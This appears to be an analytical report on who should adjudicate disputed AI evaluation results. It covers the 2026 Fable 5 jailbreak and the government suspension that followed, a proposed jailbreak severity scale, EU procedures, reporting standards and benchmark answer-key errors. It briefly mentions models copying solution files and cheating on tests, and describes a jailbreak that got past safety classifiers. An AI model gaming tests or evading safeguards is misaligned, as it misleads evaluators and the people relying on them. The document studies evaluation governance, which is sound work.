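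The point about revocable access seems to me the most serious of these for an evaluator's independence.

Sending different staff can reduce social ties, and money is already a smaller problem than it might be. METR and Transluce take no payment from the companies for these projects, though they accept free computing. OpenAI offers to pay its assessors but never makes payment depend on the results. Access is harder to protect. Transluce hopes for a broader assessment of OpenAI in early 2027, and the details are not settled, so it has a reason to stay on good terms. But METR published its threshold disagreement and its complaint about missing evidence while relying on Anthropic for access, which suggests that it has not been captured.

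An evaluator may be less dependent on any one company if it works with several at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. A company that pulled out of a joint exercise would attract attention, and METR would still have three others to study. But the companies decided which of their non-public information the report could disclose.

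Standards for evaluator independence are at an early stage. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is difficult for people who work in the company's offices on its equipment. OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, but the company told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum publishes AEF-1, a standard on minimum operating conditions, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. Such disclosure lets readers discount a report produced under bad conditions, but it doesn't stop a company from ending the evaluator's access.

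### Staff, mandate and mistakes

METR's assessment of Anthropic mainly addressed one question, yet it involved about fifteen interviews and took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for more than eleven weeks. Assessors would need many more people to keep up with every Risk Report, or with a release as quick as Astra's. Checking a single disputed grade takes far less work, so the shortage of assessors is a stronger objection to outside rulings on thresholds than to those on individual items.

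In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) considers it premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" when there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. More staff would not solve this problem. Financial auditors apply rules their profession has already agreed on, whereas assessors of loss-of-control risk have to invent many of the rules and then ask the public to trust the result.

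Nobody elected METR or gave it legal responsibility for public safety, and METR disclaims such a role in its note on GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator can establish that a model copied a solution file without a mandate, but it arguably needs one to decide how much danger the public should accept, or how sure anyone must be before treating a threshold as crossed. In METR's dispute with Anthropic, both sides thought the risk was low, and much of the remaining dispute was about how to treat a plausible but unproven crossing.

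Independent evaluators also make mistakes, and one that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target for attackers. Epoch AI had to correct FrontierMath, and METR has had security failures. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers tried to reach internal data through a part of METR's systems that it had exposed by accident. METR found no sign that they had obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

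If an outsider had final authority, its grading errors would stand until it chose to correct them. Developers are well placed to spot such errors, and METR's review of the August Risk Report suggests a way to use their knowledge. Jurkovic and colleagues clarified some wording and improved part of their methodology after feedback from Anthropic, which did not need its veto to give that feedback.

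## The case for governments

A government can't disclaim legal responsibility for public safety, as METR can. Whoever rules that a model is safe enough to sell decides how much risk millions of other people should bear, and democracies normally leave such decisions to officials whom voters can remove and courts can overrule. Governments also know things that companies and nonprofits don't. To judge whether a model would help a foreign army attack a power grid, an evaluator has to know what that army can already do, which is usually classified. Finally, governments can compel companies to cooperate. OpenAI may refuse Transluce's requests for more access, but a regulator with the right statute can fine a company for refusing.

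Anthropic accepts much of this argument. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts. Anthropic wrote the statement on June 12, a few hours after the US government had blocked its two newest models in a way that Anthropic believed did not follow those principles.

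### The bypass of Fable 5

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days earlier. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped Anthropic test these safeguards before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

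Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) describe in *The week that changed AI* how the government became involved. Amazon told Anthropic about the problem. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call on another subject, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A source familiar with Anthropic said the deadline was 90 minutes.

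At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. Anthropic said the letter gave no specifics and the government had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

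### Two grades for one jailbreak

Jailbroken with the right prompts, Fable 5 identified a number of software flaws, and in one case it wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. The dispute was about how serious this was.

Anthropic rated Amazon's findings as minor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the demonstration, even its own Claude Haiku 4.5. Some outsiders agreed. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, saw Amazon's findings and concluded that the prompts supported defensive work. However, Anthropic ran those comparisons itself, and Moussouris was not neutral. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's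 banned model* (2026) lists her among the signatories of an open letter asking the government to reverse its decision.

Officials maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous capabilities, and they also objected to how Anthropic had responded. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that the administration had acted "reluctantly". In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". If Anthropic did behave this way, that might justify a tougher response, but it wouldn't be evidence that the jailbreak was severe.

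The two sides were probably also answering different questions. Anthropic asked what an attacker would gain from the jailbreak compared with other available models. Lutnick's letter was about who might use the models at all. That would explain why his order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connects the decision to fears about access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had by then added about 50 organizations to a list of 111 that the administration had approved for access to Mythos. So the government might still have issued the order even if everyone had agreed on how severe the jailbreak was.

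### Eighteen days

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. Lutnick made the first concession on June 26, when he let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) was the first to report this. Foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic could also use the model, but Fable 5 stayed restricted. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of institutions "at any time", according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026).

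Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but which also raised more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. Anthropic, the company being tested, reported that CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If that report is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that were in place when the government issued its order.

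Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models but did not say how serious the jailbreak had been.

The withdrawal came with commitments from Anthropic, and Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists three from Lutnick's letter: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing.

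The new classifier let Anthropic and the Commerce Department end their dispute without agreeing on a grade for the jailbreak. Anthropic never conceded that it was serious, and the department never publicly withdrew its view that it was.

### A scale for the next jailbreak

Anthropic argued that part of the problem was the lack of a common measure of severity. After restoring Fable 5, it published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A scorer rates the jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores.

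- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or types of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The first criterion matters most, because a jailbreak that scores zero on it gets CJS-0 regardless of the other criteria. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that led a model to discover the Log4Shell vulnerability in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same output would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

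On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would also be CJS-0, since other models could do the same things. A government scorer who doubted Anthropic's comparisons could give it a higher grade. The scorer could also object to using other models' capabilities as the baseline. If several companies release models with dangerous hacking skills, a jailbreak of any one of them adds little to what attackers already have, so its grade falls even though the danger to the public has grown.

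The draft doesn't specify who rules when two scorers disagree. Scorers may raise a level above the calculated one if they think the formula understates the risk, but may never lower it. It isn't clear whether they can raise the level of a jailbreak that stopped at zero, which would have been the important case in June.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, recommends a standing government process in which CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and rate its severity. Its criteria overlap with Anthropic's but add whether the jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also in long tasks that the model carries out by itself. Running such a process seems the most promising role for a government in a case like Fable 5. Government testers could have checked, without relying on Anthropic,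 whether GPT-5.5 can find the same flaws, and publishing the answer would have left much less to argue about.

### What review was available

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, testified about the order before a House committee. S&P Global (2026) reports that no other agency had formally reviewed the order and that Kessler said none had to. Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a license. When a company applies for an export license, the departments of State, Defense and Energy review the application, but an is-informed letter doesn't require their approval. Kessler denied that the order was based on a phone call and said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he said that CAISI was responsible for assessments.

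Such letters are common in the semiconductor trade. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented, since it applied to every foreign national in the world. The letter's legal basis was also uncertain. People usually use an AI model over the internet without receiving a copy of it, and export control experts told Reuters that the regulations don't cover remote access.

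Anthropic had few good ways to test that objection. Export regulations generally allow a company to appeal to the department's under secretary, but that was Kessler, whose superior had signed the letter. The restriction would normally stay in force during an appeal. The 2018 statute behind the order also exempts such decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of federal agencies. Anthropic could still have argued in court that Lutnick had exceeded his legal powers or violated the Constitution, but the judge would have ruled on the limits of executive power and might never have decided how serious the jailbreak was.

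A lawsuit might also have been too slow to help, since the export order lasted eighteen days. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on military uses of its models. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, and Herrera and Nolan report that the dispute was still open in June.

That earlier feud also weakens the argument that governments are impartial. The administration that graded the jailbreak was already fighting Anthropic in court, and Just Security notes speculation that it was targeting the company. Governments are also customers of AI companies. A presidential memorandum of June 5 directs agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An agency that wants to use a model,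 or resents the company that makes it, has a stake in the grade.

Accountability to voters worked slowly and incompletely. Kessler answered questions in public only after the controls were gone. Five senators asked in a letter of August 3 what standards the administration used, what notice a company would get, and what chance it would have to submit technical evidence and to appeal (U.S. Senate, 2026). They worried that unpredictable restrictions would push customers toward Chinese models. Many people who lost access in June can't vote in American elections, and some European lawmakers described the power as a "kill switch".

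There is a good argument for letting a government act before it hears the company. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials feared, a week of hearings would have left it open to anyone who could find it. A mistaken suspension costs a company money and disrupts its customers, but the government can lift it, while nobody can reverse a successful attack on a bank or hospital. This argument doesn't justify denying the company a prompt, independent hearing afterward.

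### The executive order

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gives the government a different role. Agencies must develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model has reached that threshold, after consulting other officials. Developers can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners.

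The order therefore gives a government official final authority over one kind of threshold dispute. It gives developers no way to contest the director's ruling, and it states that it creates no rights enforceable in court. Formally, this matters little because participation is voluntary and the order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licensing system.

In practice, the choice may not feel voluntary. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's pathway. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 on June 26 at the government's request. When Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic, he wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the result a de facto licensing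 system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

Agencies had until August 1 to design the voluntary framework. Two days later the senators wrote that many questions remained about how it would work. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). The Congressional Research Service had warned in July that the order didn't define a covered frontier model, and that the reviews might miss risks if developers didn't participate or 30 days proved too short.

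Some of the secrecy is justified. If the NSA published its hacking tasks, developers could train on them and adversaries could learn what the agency finds difficult. The administration also argues that burdensome rules would slow American companies down, and Kessler told Congress that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". But the agencies could publish the procedure without the tasks, including how long a developer has to respond to a ruling and who will read its response.

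### The European procedure

The European Union has put more of this into law. Under its AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, supervises companies that provide general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check whether the provider is complying with the Act, if the documents it has obtained are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models.

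An investigation can start with an alert from the scientific panel, a group of experts who must be independent of AI providers. The panel can send one, with its reasons, when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission doesn't have to act on the alert. If it does, it may appoint independent experts to run the evaluation and may demand access to the model, including its source code. The Commission must state the legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline for its demand. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

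If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce it. It can also restrict the model or order the provider to withdraw it. The provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission takes such a measure. In an emergency the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review what it did. Under a similar rule, the Commerce Department could still have stopped Fable 5 on June 12, but it would have had to give Anthropic its reasons and a prompt hearing.

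A provider can also contest its model's classification. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category if its training used more than a set amount of computing power, but the provider can argue that its model is an exception. If the Commission designates a model on other grounds, such as benchmark results, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

A provider that disagrees with a Commission decision has about two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul it. Suing doesn't suspend the decision automatically, though the court can order a suspension. When the Commission imposes a fine, the court can cancel, reduce or increase it. On complex technical questions it usually leaves the Commission some discretion, but it checks whether the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable and complete enough to support its conclusion. A decision that depended on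 a wrong answer key could fail that check.

These powers took effect on August 2, 2026. EU court cases usually take more than a year, so judges haven't had time to show how closely they will examine an evaluation. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the Commission has begun an evaluation, since Article 92 doesn't require it to announce one. So the European system looks better than the American one partly because it hasn't yet had a public crisis like the one over Fable 5.

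### Which disputes governments could settle

Suppose both governments took an interest in the hypothetical hacking test, where the model scores 70.2% if the disputed pass on task 14 stands and 69.1% if it doesn't.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Item dispute (task 14) | Officials could regrade it, but have no duty to explain or hear an objection | The AI Office could regrade it; a court could check the evidence if a decision depended on it |
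| Rule dispute (the six copied solutions) | Officials set the rule for their own tests | The Commission sets the rule for its own evaluations, and a provider can challenge a decision that relies on it |
| Threshold dispute | The NSA director rules on hacking ability | The Commission rules on systemic risk, subject to the courts |
| What follows | Commerce can restrict access, though its legal power is disputed | The Commission can require safeguards or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |

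Both governments are strongest on the last two rows. A court or minister can end an argument about how much danger is acceptable even when the experts still disagree, because someone has to decide and they have the authority. That authority is much less useful for task 14. Whether the upload form counts as a legitimate way in depends on what the task was meant to measure, and an official is no better placed to know that than the person who wrote the task. If the task is classified, fewer people can notice if the official gets it wrong.

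Neither system covers most ordinary grading disputes. No government decides whether CORE-Bench should accept "96.12", and US advice on how to score runs in which models cheat doesn't bind the companies that publish benchmark scores. The EU AI Act also generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission might therefore have to wait for a release before it could evaluate a model like Astra, which had already reached OpenAI's Critical threshold inside the company.

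## The case for publishing the disagreement

The fourth view is that no one needs to decide disputed grades. If the evaluator publishes each one, with the reasons on each side and the score under each interpretation, readers can judge for themselves and don't have to trust a developer, an outside evaluator or a government to rule fairly.

Distrust is one reason to publish the disagreement, and another is that readers need the grade for different purposes. On task 14 of the invented hacking test, the model got in through an upload form left open by accident. A bank that wants to know whether the model can break into carelessly built servers should count that as a success, but a researcher studying attacks on login pages should not. A single ruling would discard information that one of them needs. Some evaluators already decline to choose. METR published three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, and HLE-Verified,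 a corrected edition of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, keeps a separate set of questions whose answers remain uncertain.

A single score can hide a difference between models. In its 2025 report on o3, OpenAI gave the model 59% on a version of a virology test that requires picking one correct answer, the same score as the older o1. SecureBio, the biosecurity group behind the test, later recommended a harder version that requires picking all the correct answers, on which o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests that the easier version may have hit its ceiling. Readers who see both pairs of scores can tell that the newer model had probably improved, without a ruling on which version is official.

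An adjudicator could rule on a disputed grade and publish the dissent too, so that others can check the ruling. Alternatively, disclosure could replace the adjudicator, leaving no official grade. Most of the detailed proposals take the first approach, and the second is much harder to defend.

### The STREAM standard

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) present a standard for reporting the results of chemical and biological benchmarks, which they developed with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. On each of its 28 criteria, a company's report earns half a point for providing all the minimum information, a full point for also providing all or most of the extra details, and otherwise nothing. The standard rates only the reporting, so a company could earn full marks for an honest description of a bad test.

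Four of the criteria bear directly on disagreements between people.

| Subject | Minimum | Extra details for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Human graders | Their qualifications and affiliations | How many there were and how the evaluator recruited them |
| Grading process | The instructions or rubric in brief, and whether grading was blind | The number of graders per item and the method for settling disagreements |
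| Agreement between graders | Whether agreement was high | A statistic such as Cohen's kappa, or a description if no statistic is suitable, plus any disagreement with important implications for the capability assessment |
| Interpretation of the results | Whether notable uncertainties or disagreements arose | What they were and how the company dealt with them |

If an AI judge did the grading, STREAM asks which model it was, how it graded, and whether anyone checked its grades against those of people or another AI judge.

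The method for settling disagreements affects the score. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a majority vote can suppress legitimate dissent, while a single senior expert may have too much influence. Companies should flag disagreements that affect the conclusion because an overall statistic can conceal them. In one of the standard's invented examples of good reporting, agreement is high overall, at 0.81 on a measure similar to kappa, but lowest on questions about the risks of a procedure, which may be the questions that decide whether a model seems dangerous.

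STREAM still requires less than the fourth view. In another of its examples, three graders discuss every question on which their scores differ and exclude the 7% of responses they can't agree on. A reader learns how many responses were excluded, but not which ones or what the score would have been with them included. If every excluded response could count as a pass or a failure, the score could vary by seven percentage points.

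In the example for the last row of the table, disclosure serves as a complement. Three of the eight people on a safety team object to a "Medium Risk" rating. An outside panel backs the rating two to one, and the chief executive and the head of safety keep it but add monitoring and move the next evaluation up. The public can read the objections, but the company's leaders still decide.

### How far companies comply

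Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out in spring 2025, before the standard existed. Between them, the reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria in the tally and fully met eight of those. They documented individual tests less completely. The best-documented test in the Gemini report at least partly met 5 of the 19 criteria that applied to it. The best-documented test in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23, and OpenAI's coverage of two o3 tests met 11 of 20 and 8 of 22. No report included a sample question, full details of how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or the results that would have changed the company's conclusion.

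These companies were already among the most open, and three reports from one season are weak evidence about current practice. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a broader study, used language models to score the documentation of 50 models. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. The largest gaps were on safety-critical subjects such as deception. But the scores measure how complete the documentation is overall, so a high score doesn't show that a company disclosed its graders' disagreements.

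In their study of transparency, Reed and colleagues also had to settle disagreements over grades. Two of them graded most of the tests separately, then all three discussed the differences and decided the few that remained by majority vote. They invited the companies to object before finalizing the grades, and published their reasons.

### An audit trail for leaderboards

For coding benchmarks, Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes a simple rule: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Whoever publishes a score would publish the following with it:

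- how people reviewed the benchmark, and what they removed
- any requirements that the hidden tests enforce but the task never mentions, such as a particular function name
- what the maintainer did to limit leaks of the tasks into training data
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one

The rule would also cover companies' internal benchmarks. For example, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 had scored 73.1% on one called Expert-SWE, but disclosed nothing about what the test contained or how the company had vetted it.

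An audit is much less useful without a published record of its individual decisions. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark it had recommended five months earlier, were broken. It withdrew the recommendation but, as Ganhotra points out, didn't publish its labels for individual tasks. Outsiders therefore can't recalculate a model's score without the tasks OpenAI judged broken, or dispute its judgment of a particular task. NAAIMES similarly advises evaluators who refine a rubric or another part of the test procedure to record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results.

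### Answers too dangerous to publish

A disputed answer about growing a pathogen can't go on a public website. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include frontier developers, sorts information from biological tests into three tiers. The public would get the main findings, the study's limitations and, where safe, an example question. Trusted experts and agencies would get the detailed analysis and interpretation. Private datasets and specific weaknesses in a model would stay with the developer and others responsible for managing the risk. Under this scheme, the public would not see most of the argument over a disputed biology grade.

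The scores are usually safer to publish. A statement that a model scored 53% or 63%, depending on ten disputed answers, shows how much the dispute matters, though not who is right, and reveals nothing about pathogens. If details are too sensitive to publish, STREAM lets a company show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in its report. SecureBio says in its own reports whether redactions materially affect its conclusions, and it doesn't let developers redact results to hide unfavorable findings. These are good practices, but they require the public to trust somebody who has seen the evidence, which the replacement version was meant to avoid.

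According to the Frontier Model Forum, some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. Outsiders most need to check this kind of claim, and if it is true, the model's answers should contain less that could help an attacker. The answer key may still be hazardous, however. According to UK AISI, government evaluators consider what to share an open question.

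### Training on the test

Publishing disputed items also lets developers train later models on them, deliberately or by accident. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls that public benchmark "increasingly contaminated". The usual remedy is to keep some questions private and compare a model's scores on the public and private questions. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department, recommends this but warns that a small private set isn't enough. Developers can use the published questions to generate similar ones for training, so evaluators would have to withhold a large share of the test to reduce the risk substantially.

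SecureBio goes further and reports only summary statistics, so that developers can't identify particular tasks and optimize for them. A public list of disputed grades would undo that protection.

One compromise is to publish a disputed item and retire it from the test. This often makes sense, since a question may be flawed if experts can't agree on its answer. But replacement questions cost money, and a developer could remove a hard but fair question by disputing it. Maintainers could instead publish the number of disputes, the general reasons for them and the score under each reading, and show the items only to a few reviewers.

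### Readers who pick a number

When an evaluator publishes several scores, people can quote whichever suits them, and a developer will probably put the most flattering one on its launch page. Caveats may not help much. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it still reported a SWE-Bench Pro score, with a note about evidence that models had memorized the tasks. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who reorganizes a team because of a benchmark score in a sales presentation, without learning what was wrong with the benchmark.

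Companies already choose how to present their results, and disclosure at least makes that choice easier to detect. Where it can, SecureBio publishes its own report alongside the developer's so that nobody takes its findings out of context. Evaluators could also commit to a headline figure before the test. STREAM has a similar criterion for conclusions. To earn full credit, a company must state whether it registered in advance, publicly or with a credible third party, which results would have changed its conclusion. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues studied met even the minimum for that criterion.

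### When a decision needs one answer

Buyers can act on different readings of the same results, but a company has to make a single decision about whether to release a model. Whether this defeats the case for disclosure depends on how much the disputed grades matter.

Suppose a company tests two models on 100 questions about laboratory troubleshooting. It has announced that a score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill, and that a score of 60% or more calls for further testing. (The threshold comes from one of STREAM's invented examples.) For each model, graders disagree about ten answers, all of which would fail under a strict reading and pass under a lenient one.

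| | Undisputed passes | Strict score | Score without the ten | Lenient score | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 35 of 90 | 35% | 38.9% | 45% | Below 60% on every reading |
| Model B | 53 of 90 | 53% | 58.9% | 63% | Depends on the reading |

Disclosure is enough for model A, because all 1,024 ways of marking the ten disputed answers pass or fail give a score from 35% to 45%. Excluding those answers also gives a score in that range. The company can publish the lowest and highest scores without resolving the dispute. The small number of questions doesn't justify the opposite conclusion either, since the 95% confidence interval around a score of 45 out of 100 only reaches about 55%.

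More generally, if a model has *p* undisputed passes and *d* disputed answers on a test of *n* questions with threshold *T*, the disputes can't change which side of the threshold it falls on when

$$\frac{p+d}{n} < T \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{p}{n} \geq T$$

In this test, the disputes matter only if the model has between 50 and 59 undisputed passes. Model B has 53. Publishing its two scores shows everyone what is in dispute, but the company still has to decide whether to order more tests. If it doesn't, it has in effect settled the dispute by accepting a reading that puts the model below 60%, whether or not it admits this, and publishing both scores makes that decision harder to see.

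A supporter of the replacement version could propose a default rule that a model is treated as having crossed a threshold if the readings fall on both sides of it. Anthropic did something similar when it couldn't tell whether Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1. For model B, the rule would lead to further testing, which is a small burden if it avoids having to settle ten grades.

Someone must still decide which answers count as disputed. If the company recorded only six of model B's ten disputes and failed the other four answers, the lenient score would fall to 59% and the default rule would not apply. A critic could also abuse the rule by raising weak objections to failed answers until the lenient score reached 60%. The rule therefore works only if somebody other than the company and its critics can decide whether an objection is serious enough to count.

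## Wrong answer keys and faulty tests

If a short calculation shows that the answer key is wrong, it hardly matters whether a developer, an outside evaluator or a government has the final say, because any honest judge would rule the same way. Authority matters most in disputes that no calculation can settle. Several groups have checked well-known benchmarks question by question, and their results give a rough idea of how common each type of dispute is.

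PHYBench, a physics benchmark, has a question about three identical balls on a smooth table, tied together by a rope, with a fourth ball resting on top. Each ball weighs *P*, and the model must find the tension in the rope. GPT-5.6 Sol answered *P*/(3√6), while the key gives √6*P*/18. The two are equal, since multiplying the top and bottom of the first by √6 produces the second. The benchmark's scoring program compares how expressions are written, and gave the model zero.

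MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, has a question about what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the answer key, both fall. But the purchase adds as much to domestic spending as it subtracts from net exports, so GDP stays the same. Correcting an error like this requires no special authority.

### FrontierMath

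Epoch AI designed FrontierMath so that grading would require no judgment. The model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often a large number or a symbolic expression, and a program compares that answer with the key. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem. The launch announcement, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20.

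FrontierMath had more errors than first estimated. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) cites an estimated error rate of 7% from the original release and uses 10% to be conservative, although Epoch AI then knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid and began a full human review. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the version released on June 12 addressed errors in 42% of the 350 problems, of which Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12.

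The early estimates were probably so low because a typical problem takes a specialist hours to solve, and a reviewer who only reads a proposed solution can miss a mistake that solving the problem from scratch would expose. Models can now solve problems from scratch without taking up those hours of a specialist's time.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". Every model's score rose, but the rankings stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 came first, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, the hardest set.

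Epoch AI had already ruled on two Tier 4 problems in January, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In one case the grader was at fault, so Epoch AI regraded the saved answers, and five model configurations gained a point. In the other, the problem statement was wrong, which made the old answers useless. Epoch AI reran the corrected problem on every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and two of them solved it. Limiting the rerun saved money, but it meant the weaker models were never tested on the corrected problem.

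Outsiders can't check most of this work, because Epoch AI has published only 12 of the problems. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to some of the others. If there is a proof that an answer key was wrong, few people can read it.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 very hard questions from many fields. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, estimated that 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. It had noticed the errors while testing its own agent. Scale AI, which maintains the exam with the Center for AI Safety, responded by rechecking the questions and revising its paper, but put the error rate at 18%. Answers in these subjects often depend on published papers rather than a calculation, so two careful reviews can reach different totals.

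The largest audit of the exam, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), came from Alibaba, which also develops the Qwen models. It reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several AI models attempted each question eight times, and Alibaba's experts made the decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. For the flawed questions that seemed repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections, and Alibaba's experts chose or combined them to produce 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain.

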